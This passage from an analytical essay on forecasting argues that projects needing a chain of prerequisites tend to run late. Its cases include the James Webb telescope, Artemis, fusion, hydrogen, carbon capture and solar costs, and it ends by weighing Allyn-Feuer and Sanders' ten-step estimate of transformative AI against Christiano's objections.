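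Funding can also turn a small technical delay into a large one. A manager who asked for another year to finish a technology risked losing the money for the next phase, so it was safer to proceed before the technology was ready. Long programs are also exposed to politics for longer. By the Pentagon's averages, an 11-year program went through 11 annual budgets, four program managers and seven Secretaries of Defense. If immature technology delays a program by three years, there are three more budgets in which someone can cut it.

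A program that starts with several technologies at level 3 is likely to be late, whether the technologies cause the delay or merely tend to come with unrealistic promises. The difference may not matter much to a forecaster, but it matters a great deal to a manager, because waiting for the technologies to mature would prevent the delay only if they are its cause.

### The James Webb Space Telescope

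The James Webb Space Telescope, which NASA built with the European and Canadian space agencies to observe the early universe in infrared light, shows how a project can be late after its technologies are ready. Its official plans changed as follows:

| Plan | Launch date | Cost to NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s, early concept | 2007 | $1 billion or less |
| 2009 baseline | June 2014 | $5.0 billion |
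| 2011 replan | October 2018 | $8.8 billion |
| 2018 replan | March 2021 | $9.7 billion |
| Actual | December 25, 2021 | About $9.7 billion |

New technology is a good explanation for why the James Webb Space Telescope missed its first planned launch date, in 2007. The design depended on ten inventions, including lightweight mirrors, a sunshield as big as a tennis court, and a refrigerator for one of the instruments. Nine of them passed an independent review of their maturity in January 2007, and the refrigerator reached its milestone that April. The technologies were then ready to design around, but NASA could hardly have launched the telescope that same year.

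By 2009, the program met GAO's recommended standard for spacecraft. The launch still slipped by another seven and a half years, and the cost nearly doubled. In 2010, an independent panel led by John Casani attributed the problems to budgeting and program management, and praised the technical work. NASA had approved too small a budget with too little in reserve, so managers had to postpone work and pay more for it later. The replan that followed accounts for 52 of the 90 months of delay after the baseline.

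Assembling and testing the telescope caused most of the other 38 months of delay, although the pandemic contributed near the end. This stage shows merge bias. The half with the mirrors and instruments arrived at the contractor's factory in California in early 2018, but engineers did not join it to the half with the sunshield and the spacecraft's own systems until August 2019. Finishing the mirrors sooner would not have brought the launch forward.

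Some mistakes during this period were mundane. Workers cleaned propulsion valves with the wrong solvent, and fasteners came loose from the sunshield's cover during an acoustic test. In 2018, a second independent board, led by Tom Young, blamed human error, excessive optimism, the system's complexity, and a lack of experience with things like the sunshield. Because of that inexperience, the delay can't be divided neatly between new technology and integration. The sunshield's materials were mature in 2007, but nobody had ever folded, attached and tested one that size.

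A 2009 forecast based only on whether each technology was ready would have missed nearly all of the delay that followed. Integration was in effect another prerequisite, unlisted like the sixth one for the deep-heat plant.

### What the Artemis landing needs

NASA's Artemis program aims to land astronauts on the Moon for the first time since 1972. Two companies are building landers. SpaceX's is a version of its Starship, 52 meters tall, and Blue Origin's Blue Moon is 16 meters tall. Creech, in *NASA's Human Landing System*, lists what both companies still have to do. For Starship, the main prerequisites are:

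- a heavy rocket that SpaceX can reuse quickly. NASA's milestones for late 2026 and 2027 still include Starship's first orbital flight, the first catch of a returning ship and the first reuse of the newest type of booster.
- refueling in orbit. Spacecraft have transferred conventional propellants since 1978, but nobody has pumped hundreds of tonnes of supercold methane and oxygen from one ship to another. SpaceX has moved some oxygen between the tanks of a single ship. It had not tried a transfer between two by its 13th test flight in July 2026, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026).
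- storage of that propellant for long periods. A long-duration test in orbit is still to come.
- a landing on the Moon without a crew. NASA wants one from each company.

These prerequisites affect each other. Starship uses most of its propellant getting to orbit, so tankers have to refill it before it can go to the Moon. Supercold propellant boils away as it warms, so slow launches or poor storage would increase the number of tankers needed. *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (Dinner, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, nobody could say how many tankers would be needed, and that the plan calls for refueling in two separate orbits.

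If a tanker flight failed, SpaceX could launch another one as long as enough propellant remained, so no particular tanker is necessary. Multiplying the chance of success for each flight gives 60% for ten flights at 95% each and 46% for fifteen, but this calculation is right only if every failure ends the mission. A failure that grounded the whole fleet for months would end it, so the risk lies mostly in faults that all the tankers share.

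The landing also needs things neither lander company controls, including the rocket and capsule that carry the crew. NASA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), calls launch infrastructure and new spacesuits essential in its *Semiannual Report* (2026). It has also warned that the aging infrastructure needs $1 billion in upgrades to handle the Artemis launches (Dinner, 2026, *NASA's aging infrastructure can't handle Artemis launches without $1 billion in upgrades*).

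### How the landing date moved

| When NASA or the White House set the date | Target for the first crewed landing |
|---|---|
| Before March 2019 | 2028 |
| March 2019 | 2024 |
| November 2021 | 2025 at the earliest |
| January 2024 | September 2026 |
| December 2024 | Mid-2027 |
| February 2026 | 2028 |

The biggest single change in this table moved the landing earlier, for political reasons. In March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence called for a landing within five years, four years sooner than NASA had planned. When NASA gave up on 2024, its administrator, Bill Nelson, said the target had never been technically feasible. He also blamed Congress for providing too little money and Blue Origin for a lawsuit over the lander contract. A week after NASA delayed the landing by one year, Euronews' *Moon landing delayed by 'several years,' says NASA watchdog* (2021) reported that the agency's watchdog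 already expected a longer delay.

Merge bias is clearer in the two delays of 2024. NASA attributed them mainly to the crew capsule, whose heat shield had unexpectedly lost material on an uncrewed flight in 2022. The lander and the spacesuits were also behind, so the landing would not have happened in 2025 even with a perfect heat shield. When several parts are late, the one officials name as the cause may just be the one that forced them to announce the delay.

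In late February 2026 NASA changed Artemis III from a Moon landing to a test in which the capsule will dock with the landers in Earth orbit. Aerospace America (2026) reports in *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* that officials consider the mission on track for mid-2027, but *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (Wall, 2026) notes that they have not announced a firm date. Creech gives early 2028 for Artemis IV, which is now the first landing, and late 2028 for a second one. NASA will choose between the landers once testing shows which is better, according to *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (CBS News, 2026).

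Under the new plan, the landing needs only one of the two landers, so that requirement is disjunctive. To use invented numbers, suppose each lander has an independent 50% chance of being ready by the end of 2028, and everything else has a 70% chance. The chance of a landing is then 35% with one lander and 53% with two. The docking test is supposed to include both landers, which makes it conjunctive. It needs three launches, all from Cape Canaveral. If the crew's rocket and the two landers each had an independent 70% chance of being ready by mid-2027, the chance of having all three would be 34%. NASA could avoid waiting for both landers by flying with whichever is ready, but it would learn less about the other.

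NASA's current leaders put most of the blame for the program's history on institutions. *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces a speech in which Isaacman cites "institutional inertia, misplaced priorities, and decades of decisions". Isaacman has just changed the plan, so he has an obvious reason to criticize the old one, but an audit independently supports some of his criticism. *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds* (Dinner, 2026) reports that contracts for Artemis hardware that NASA has since canceled had reached $5.9 billion.

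The landing is about four years late compared with the 2024 target, but still on time compared with NASA's plan from before 2019. The 2024 date was mainly a political goal, so counting its failure as evidence about how well engineers predict technology would exaggerate their error.

Technology will matter more to whether NASA meets the present date. To land a crew on Starship in early 2028, SpaceX has a little over a year to reach orbit, transfer propellant between ships, show that it can store the propellant, and land on the Moon without a crew. Blue Origin also has several steps to complete, starting with returning its New Glenn rocket to flight. Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans* (2026) describes the overall goal as a landing by the end of 2028, so Artemis IV could slip by several months and still meet that goal.

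## Energy technologies: late arrivals and early ones

Energy forecasts have included large errors in both directions, whereas weapons, telescopes and students' theses mostly arrive late. Fusion power is decades behind the dates planners gave for it in the 1970s, while solar power became cheap much faster than the leading models projected. Energy is therefore a better test of whether forecasts about chains always err towards optimism.

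### What a fusion power plant needs

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because other fuels need far higher temperatures. Even this mixture must reach about 100 million degrees, when it is a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles. The most developed machine for holding the plasma is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber surrounded by powerful magnets.

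A commercial plant has at least four prerequisites:

- sustained net energy. Engineers measure this with Q, the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy that goes into heating the plasma. A plant needs a Q well above 1, because it also has to power its own equipment and loses much of the heat when it turns it into electricity.
- materials that last. The reaction throws out fast neutrons, which damage the structure around the plasma and make it radioactive.
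- tritium breeding. Tritium is radioactive and extremely scarce in nature, so the plant has to make its own by letting the neutrons strike lithium.
- a competitive cost.

The neutrons carry about 80% of the energy, so the layer around the plasma has to capture their heat, use them to breed fuel, and shield the magnets. A change that improves one of these functions can easily make another worse.

### The 1976 plan and its missing budget

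ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) is an unusually careful forecast. ERDA, then the US government's energy research agency, described five programs, which it called Logics, and gave each its own date for a demonstration reactor that could lead to commercial plants.

| Program | Pace | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level of funding | Possibly never | No total |
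| Logic II | Moderate growth, with new projects waiting for funds | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Up to Logic IV, going faster would have cost slightly less in total, because the program would have paid its running costs for fewer years.

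The plan also allowed for technical surprises. It listed 21 elements that a reactor needed, four in physics and seventeen in engineering and technology, including materials, tritium and economics. Under Logic III, good results in a 1979 assessment would have brought the tokamak reactor forward to 1995, and mediocre ones would have pushed it back to 2005. If tokamaks performed poorly, a different kind of magnetic trap might have produced a reactor by 2004 or 2007. ERDA therefore expected technical results to move the date by about a decade, while funding could determine whether a reactor arrived as early as 1990 or not at all.

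Logic III needed its annual budget to rise from $410 million in 1978 to almost $880 million in 1988, before inflation. Congress wrote the goal of a reactor by 2000 into law in 1980, just as the energy crisis was ending. According to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, the government never carried out the law's provisions, and fusion funding fell steeply in the 1980s and 1990s. By 1986 the budget was worth about half its peak of a decade earlier. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor started up in December 1982, about eighteen months late, and the United States never built the three larger machines that were supposed to follow it.

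The cuts came despite the program's substantial technical progress in those years. Washington had lost its sense of urgency about energy and was worried about the federal deficit. The cuts left ERDA's forecast for 1998 untested, because it was conditional on funding that didn't come. The program the country paid for was closer to Logic I.

People who remember the plan as "fusion by 1998" leave out its condition, which was full funding. Suppose a planner in 1976 gave the reactor a 50% chance of running by 1998 with full funding, no chance without it, and a 20% chance that Congress would keep paying for twenty years. The chance of a reactor by 1998 would then have been 10%. Anyone who heard only the date could have been misled even if the planner was right about the engineering.

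Later US targets slipped too. According to the American Institute of Physics, a review panel's 1995 report gave the program's goal as a demonstration reactor by about 2025 and commercial plants by about 2040. Over the previous nineteen years, the target date for the demonstration reactor had moved back by about 27 years.

### ITER's moving start date

Money explains much less of the delay to ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France. Design work on it began after the 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, and its members now include the European Union, the United States, Russia, China, Japan, India and South Korea.

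When ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected the reactor to produce its first plasma in 2016. Their 2010 schedule moved this to 2019, and their 2016 schedule moved it to 2025. In 2024, ITER's managers proposed starting research operations in 2034, which was again ten years away.

The last of these changes is less serious than it looks, because the first plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief test of an incomplete machine, whereas the 2034 plan starts with a much more complete one. Operation with deuterium and tritium, which matters more for a power plant, was delayed only from 2035 to 2039.

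ITER has had technical problems. For example, vessel sections were the wrong shape at the joints, and cooling pipes cracked. It is also a clear example of merge bias, because the members supply most of the parts and the assembly team needs all of them. ITER will not generate electricity and will test only small sections of a tritium-breeding layer, so a forecaster who treats its success as the arrival of fusion power leaves out most of the chain of prerequisites.

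### Private fusion companies

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that grew out of MIT, hopes to reach net energy much sooner with a smaller tokamak called SPARC. SPARC's main innovation is stronger magnets, made from materials that conduct electricity without resistance at relatively high temperatures. Shankland (2026) explains the company's case in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*. Shankland is the company's head of content, so the article is advocacy, but it contains some solid evidence.

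Outside physicists who reviewed the early design mainly doubted that the company could build the magnets, so the company worked on those first. It tested a large prototype in 2021 and a second type of magnet in 2024, and had tested 13 production magnets by August 2026. SPARC also has more than one way to reach a Q above 1. Its operators can run the magnets at full strength with the plasma in a fairly relaxed state, or use a weaker field with a hotter, higher-pressure plasma. The design aims for a Q above 10, so SPARC could fall well short of that target and still exceed 1.

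When the company raised $1.8 billion in 2021, it was aiming for net energy in 2025. In late August 2026, SPARC had not started. Shankland expected it to start "in coming months" and then build up gradually from a first plasma. The National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers, was still the only machine with a Q above 1. Helion, another American company, said in 2021 that its Polaris machine would produce net electricity in 2024, but Polaris only began operating at the end of that year.

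Delays of a year or two are small compared with ITER's, and investors seem untroubled by them. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced another $1 billion in funding in July, bringing its total to $4 billion. August (2026) reports in *Less Than 10 Years?* that the company has also applied to connect a power plant to the grid in the 2030s.

SPARC would settle only part of the first prerequisite, because it will run in pulses and is not a power plant. Tritium breeding is still at the research stage. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026) announces that the company has joined a British program on tritium breeding. Success with SPARC would be good evidence about the company's engineering and would attract more money, so it should raise the probabilities of the later prerequisites. It would provide much less evidence about how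 long a reactor wall lasts.

### Hydrogen plants that did not open on time

Green hydrogen and carbon capture use existing equipment, but most of their planned projects have come online late or not at all.

A green hydrogen plant uses renewable electricity to split water in a machine called an electrolyser. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt, 2025) tracked 190 projects around the world that developers had announced for 2023. In 2021 they totalled 4.3 gigawatts (GW) of new capacity. Developers cut the figure to 2.6 GW in 2022 and 1 GW in 2023, and only 0.3 GW opened that year, or 7% of the original total. The equivalent share for 2022 was 6%.

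If anything, the 7% overstates how much opened on time, because it compares everything that opened, including projects announced after 2021, with everything announced in 2021. Virtually none of the capacity announced in 2021 opened on time. Developers delayed 86% of it, and the other 14% disappeared from the database, which usually but not always means cancellation. Of the capacity announced in 2022, a year before it was due, 3% opened on time.

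A firm commitment did little to keep projects on schedule. No project that was still a concept or a feasibility study in 2021 or 2022 opened on time in 2023. Among projects that had a final investment decision or were under construction in 2022, only 8% of capacity opened on time.

A hydrogen developer needs:

- electrolysers at a bearable price
- cheap renewable power
- pipelines or storage to get the gas to customers
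- customers who will sign long contracts
- a subsidy or regulation that covers the gap with fossil fuels

Five independent conditions with a 59% chance each would have a 7% chance of all being met, but the real conditions are far from independent. A steelmaker won't convert its furnaces until it is sure of a hydrogen supply, and a bank won't finance the supply until the steelmaker has signed. Each party may be ready and still wait for the others, whereas the teams working on the deep-heat plant could at least develop the turbine while they waited for the drill.

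Odenweller and Ueckerdt blame rising equipment and financing costs, a lack of buyers, and late or unclear government support. GH2 (2025), an industry body that promotes green hydrogen, also says investment, infrastructure and purchase contracts are too limited. A delayed subsidy can hold up every step, so it is a common cause of delay. The pandemic, the European energy crisis and higher interest rates may have been others, which would make 2022 and 2023 unusually bad years.

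*Hydrogen project evaluation*, a later update by Ueckerdt at the Austrian university IT:U, reports that only 0.5 GW (4%) of the 12.5 GW announced one year earlier opened on time. Capacity has grown by more than 50% a year for five years, but the announcements were still a very poor guide to when any given amount of it would open.

### Carbon capture projects that were never built

Carbon capture and storage (CCS) takes carbon dioxide from a power station or factory and puts it underground. *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* (Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell, 2024) reports that 88% of the capacity planned between 1972 and 2018 never came into operation. For projects at power stations, the figure was above 90%. The world can now capture 0.04 billion tonnes a year, compared with the roughly 0.27 billion it could capture if developers had built everything in the first wave of plans.

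This 88% is a worse result than the hydrogen figures because it is the share of capacity that never came online, whereas most of the late hydrogen projects may still open.

CCS needs capture equipment, a pipeline or ship, a storage site, and somebody willing to pay for the service. Companies have used the technology commercially for about fifty years, mainly to push more oil out of old fields, so a missing invention can't be the main problem. Energi og Klima's *New research*, an interview with Kazlou, reports that the industry often complains about having to create new value chains.

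Kazlou and colleagues use early nuclear power in the United States, where 45% of planned capacity failed, as an optimistic case for CCS. Nuclear plants are also large, expensive and complicated, but the technology was more established then than CCS is now. CCS plans announced by 2022 would capture 0.34 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in 2030 if all of them succeeded, but only 0.07 billion at CCS's historical failure rate. If developers doubled their plans by 2025 and failed only as often as the nuclear industry, the total would be 0.37 billion.

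Today's projects are more varied than the first wave and include more of the kinds that have tended to succeed. Adjusting for this, Kazlou and colleagues still expect about 76% of planned capacity to go unbuilt. A forecaster using a base rate for large chained projects should likewise adjust it for the mix of projects.

### How models missed the fall in solar costs

Forecasts of solar power erred in the opposite direction. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine research teams had made the projections with integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. Governments use these models to plan climate policy.

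The average projection was for costs to fall by 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, an annual fall of 2.6% leaves the cost at 77% of its starting level, 6% leaves it at 54%, and 15% leaves it at 20%. By the end of the decade, the cost implied by the average projection was therefore almost four times the actual cost.

The modelers called these results projections rather than forecasts because each one assumed a particular set of policies. But Way and colleagues found that the projected costs of solar electricity were too high even in the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest technical progress.

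Part of the error came from limits that modelers added by hand. Many models used a floor cost, a level below which they did not let solar costs fall, and real costs repeatedly fell below it. Others capped how fast the world could build solar plants. Modelers added these limits because a model that accounts for future drops in solar costs may otherwise build an absurd amount of solar immediately. But every such limit pushes the results towards expensive solar power and little of it.

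A simpler method uses Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft production, which holds that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever built doubles. Way and colleagues cite a 2010 forecast based on this law that came far closer to the solar costs of 2020 than any of the major models did. Researchers have also tested a version with error ranges on 50 technologies, making about 6,000 forecasts using only the data available at earlier dates. For forecasts up to twenty years ahead, the errors were about as large as the method predicted.

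These tests used the actual production figures for the later years, so they show how well the law predicts cost when production is known. A forecaster in 2010 would also have had to predict how many panels the world would buy.

### Experts against models

Experts didn't forecast the costs of energy technologies better than simple trends did. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way, Verdolini and colleagues, 2021) checked experts' estimates, and those from four statistical methods that extend past costs, against the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts.

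*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by the Italian climate research center CMCC, reports that the models' central estimates were closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies. The models' ranges were also much more likely to contain the actual cost, while the experts' ranges were too narrow. But both methods gave central estimates that were too high for five of the six.

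Six technologies over one decade is a small sample, and shared factors such as climate policy and cheap manufacturing in China affected them. The researchers warn against concluding that models always beat experts. But the results do show that pessimism about costs wasn't limited to the large climate models.

The error persisted even after it was well known. *Clean technology cost projections* says many recent projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. According to pv magazine, a comparison of 40 studies and 150 scenarios found a few that had matched the fall in large-scale solar prices from 2020 to 2022, but none that predicted the plunge after the collapse in the price of polysilicon, the panels' main raw material.

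Not every new technology will get cheaper the way solar has. Way and colleagues note that most technologies' costs have stayed roughly flat after inflation. The cost of CCS has not fallen in fifty years, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Solar is famous partly because it did so well, so studying it in hindsight makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they generally are.

### Why solar power did not have to wait

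Solar power has been on sale since its first commercial use in 1958. For decades it served small markets that would pay a high price, such as satellites and places far from the grid. Sales in each market funded production that lowered the price enough to reach the next. This was possible because a panel that converts only 10% of sunlight is still useful to some buyers, whereas a fusion machine that produces 90% of the energy it uses has no energy to sell.

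Panels are also small and identical. A factory makes millions of them, so engineers can try a change, see the result within weeks and copy it everywhere. A fusion program may get to learn from a full-sized machine, such as ITER, only once every decade or two, so it has far fewer chances to correct design flaws.

Solar power also did not need any particular invention. Cheaper silicon, thinner wafers, better cells and larger factories could each cut its cost, even if one of the others stalled. Way and colleagues note that the costs of such technologies are predictable even when the innovations behind them are not. A forecaster who multiplied the probabilities of the breakthroughs thought necessary for cheap solar power would have treated a set of alternatives as a chain of prerequisites.

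Hydrogen production combines the two patterns. Factories can mass-produce the electrolyser's core, called the stack, but engineers have to design much of the surrounding plant for each site. A forecaster who applies the stack's learning rate to the whole plant will overestimate how fast its cost will fall. *The structure of technological learning* found that reasonable models of electrolyser costs give materially different forecasts even with the same learning rate, because they make different assumptions about whether experience with one part, region or design lowers costs for others.

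### How interdependent parts slow improvement

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, offer a mathematical explanation for the difference. In their model, a technology consists of n components, each with a cost. Changing a component also changes the costs of the others that depend on it. If each component affects d components, counting itself, an attempt at innovation goes as follows:

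1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and the d − 1 others that it affects.
3. Keep the new design if the combined cost of those d components falls, and otherwise go back to the old one.

Improvement slows as d grows because several random costs are rarely all low. Suppose new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and every component already costs 0.1. Changing one component lowers its cost 10% of the time. If two components change together, their new costs must add up to less than 0.2, which happens 2% of the time. With three, the total must be less than 0.3, which happens 0.45% of the time.

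In the long run, cost in the model falls in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of attempts and

α = 1/(γ × d)

Here γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. It equals 1 when new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere in their range, as in this table:

| Components that change together (d) | Cost after each doubling of attempts | Cost after 1,000 times as many attempts |
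|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of the previous level | 0.1% |
| 2 | 71% | 3% |
| 3 | 79% | 10% |
| 5 | 87% | 25% |

The number of components, n, doesn't appear in the formula for α. A design with many parts takes longer to start improving but eventually improves at the same rate as one with few parts, if each part affects the same small number of others. A long list of parts is therefore weaker evidence of slow progress than dense connections between them. The layer around a fusion plasma, which has conflicting functions, is a good example of a densely connected design.

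Real components differ in how many others they affect. Engineers can improve a component by changing it directly or by changing another component that affects it, and the easiest of these routes sets its pace. The component whose easiest route is hardest limits how fast the whole technology improves. If one component is the bottleneck, costs stay flat for long periods and then drop suddenly when somebody improves it. Progress is steadier and easier to forecast when many components are equally hard to improve.

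The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that engineers choose new designs at random, which they don't. The formula describes the cost of something that already works, so it cannot predict when a missing prerequisite will arrive. It also counts attempts instead of years. A mass-produced panel gets more attempts per year than a reactor, which gives it a second advantage.

Its central prediction has some empirical support. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* estimated how strongly the parts of each technology interact in 27 fields by counting words in patents that suggest interaction problems. Fields with fewer of these words tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation is moderate and the measure is crude, which leaves plenty of room for other causes.

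Forecasters can use the same idea before a technology has any cost history. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much it must be customized for each site. Analysts then look up how fast costs have fallen for similar technologies. When Sievert and colleagues tested this on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%. Experts seem to judge a technology's design complexity much more reliably than its future price.

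### How much of the net-zero path is not yet for sale

The International Energy Agency publishes a scenario in which the world reaches net-zero emissions by 2050. In the 2021 edition, technologies that were still prototypes or demonstrations provided almost half of the emissions cuts in 2050. In the 2023 edition, the share was about 35%.

Some technologies had moved closer to the market in those two years, including a battery that uses sodium instead of lithium. But the IEA had also changed its pathway, cutting the carbon capture needed by 2030 from 1.7 billion tonnes a year to 1 billion between the same two editions. Kazlou and colleagues consider even the lower figure almost certainly out of reach. Odenweller and Ueckerdt describe a similar reduction for electrolysers, which they attribute both to hydrogen's setbacks and to the rapid progress of alternatives such as electric vehicles and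 electric heating.

The 35% is a share of emissions cuts, not the probability that the world will reach net zero. To estimate that probability, a forecaster would have to ask which immature technologies have substitutes. Cheaper batteries can replace hydrogen in a car, but they can't replace it as a chemical reactant in steelmaking.

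## Does transformative AI need a long chain of steps?

Advanced AI may resemble fusion power, which needs several difficult technologies at once, or solar power, which kept improving by whichever route was easiest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make the fullest case for a long chain, estimating a 0.4% chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 based on ten required steps. Other forecasters think far fewer steps are needed to reach AI that can automate AI research, and some think the remaining steps could follow quickly.

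### The ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their forecast for a 2023 essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. They took the contest's definition of AGI to mean AI in use at scale by 2043, doing most human work for under $25 an hour. That is a much stricter test than requiring AI to have an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Neither self-driving vehicles that replaced every human driver nor a superhuman AI that cost too much to run would pass it.

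| Step, by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Nobody knows how to write them, but progress is promising |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | Many skills take people years of practice and feedback |
| Running cost below $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% | Computers are far less efficient than brains |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | Robots still fail at basic tasks, but they are improving |
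| Much greater production of chips and power | 46% | Easy if AGI needs 100,000 silicon wafers, nearly impossible if it needs a billion |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Governments will probably react to threats to jobs and security |
| No delay caused by AI | 90% | An expensive early AGI might itself advise people to slow down |
| No derailment by war | 70% | An invasion of Taiwan would stop most production of AI chips |
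| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | Engineered pandemics become more likely |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | Investment could dry up |

The five technical steps multiply to 1.1%, and the five risks of delay cut that to 0.4%.

The cost step has the lowest estimate, so revising it could change the result most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the human brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second and computers at about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve by a factor of 100 at most within fifteen years. That leaves a factor of 1,000, so AGI would have to work with a thousandth of the brain's computation. They gave an 80% chance that the computation AGI needs is within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's in either direction. A bell curve with that spread, on a scale of powers of ten, gives about a 17% chance that AGI needs a thousandth or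 less, close to their 16%. If the middle of the curve is too high by a factor of 1,000, the chance is 50% and the overall probability triples.

If ten steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 79% for the whole chain to reach even 10%. So Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defended their list against the two main criticisms behind the multiple-stage fallacy, which are that forecasters don't adjust each step's probability enough for the success of earlier steps and that they overlook other routes to the same outcome.

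They said that conditioning made some of their figures very different from the ones they would give today. They assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than now, but they also thought that success would make later trouble more likely. A country that expects a rival's AGI to destroy its exports and military power has more reason to attack, and voters who fear for their jobs have more reason to demand regulation. Some of the dependence is therefore negative, unlike in the deep-heat example, where each success raised the odds of the remaining steps, so better conditioning does not necessarily raise the total.

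As for other routes, they said they had kept the steps generic, without assuming any particular algorithm. They firmly assumed only that the AI would run on transistors from expensive semiconductor factories.

### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought it was a mistake to multiply these factors at all. He compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed numbers will be above its average. That chance is 50%, but multiplying the chances that each number will be above its own average gives 1 in 32, or about 3%. This is far too low because a high number can make up for a low one.

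Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, not separate ones. Christiano answered that the objection still applied, and he was right about his example. If the five numbers are independent, each has a 50% chance of being high whatever the others are. Multiplying these probabilities correctly gives a 3% chance that all five are high, but the outcome didn't require all five to be high.

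How far this applies to AGI depends on the step. A cheap AI worker can come from efficient software or efficient chips, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for that by combining a range for each in the cost step. Christiano withdrew part of his criticism when he saw this. But better software also makes other steps easier. Software that needs a tenth of the computation also needs roughly a tenth of the chips and power, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated separately. They do say that the need for chips depends on the need for computation, but their single figure of 46% doesn't show how easy that step becomes if the software is efficient.

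Christiano also thought that very capable AI could do physical work with existing robots, while weak AI would need superhuman ones. Sanders doubted that existing robots could do most jobs even with human-level AI controlling them. His evidence was that remote-controlled robots are rare, although many people worldwide would operate one for a dollar an hour. This is a good argument about human-level AI, but Christiano said he had meant AI well above that level.

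They disagreed about learning speed for a similar reason. Christiano said that people learn most physical skills within ten years and that a company can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI at once, so he couldn't see why learning should take until 2043. Sanders replied that self-driving cars were learning more slowly than teenagers despite huge investment. Go programs can practice in a perfect simulation, but a car has to learn in real traffic, where feedback on its mistakes is expensive. He also said this step depended heavily on when the algorithms arrived. If they arrived in 2038, developers would have only about four years to train the AI for nearly every human task.

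Another problem is that a war or pandemic could slow AGI without preventing it, so Christiano asked what the 70% for war referred to. Sanders explained that it was the chance that no war would delay AGI past 2043, and that most wars would not. The risk looked large to him because he expected AGI, if it came at all, to come close to 2043. Christiano replied that this made war one of many influences on the date, and that a fair list would also include influences that could make AGI arrive sooner.

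Christiano and Sanders eventually agreed that their main disagreement was about how fast AI would improve itself. Christiano expected automated research to shorten every later step. Sanders accepted that if he was wrong about this, the paper's conditional probabilities would look too low and too independent.

Automated research would then be a common cause behind all five technical steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 50% chance of taking over research by the early 2030s, and that each technical step has a 90% chance if it does. If the risks of delay stay the same, the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 becomes about 11%, almost all of it from cases with automated research. A forecaster who accepts this structure should focus on whether AI can do research and spend very little time on robots.

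### The estimates after three and a half years

The 60% for algorithms now looks too low. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

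Progress has also become faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improve two to three times as fast as other models on three measures. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. These results do not raise the probability of this step to 100%, because mathematics is unusually easy to check and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were asking about nearly every human task. But a 40% chance that the algorithms will still be missing in 2043 would be hard to defend.

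The cost estimate of 16% is probably too low as well, though the evidence is less direct. Christiano had pointed out that AI already matched people on many visual tasks, even though the comparison with brains implied that this would take millions of times more computation than anybody had ever used. Research mathematics is now another example. Customers also find AI worth its price for a growing amount of work. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026. However, revenue does not measure the cost of an hour's work, and the $25 limit applies to nearly all jobs, including those that AI cannot yet do at any price.

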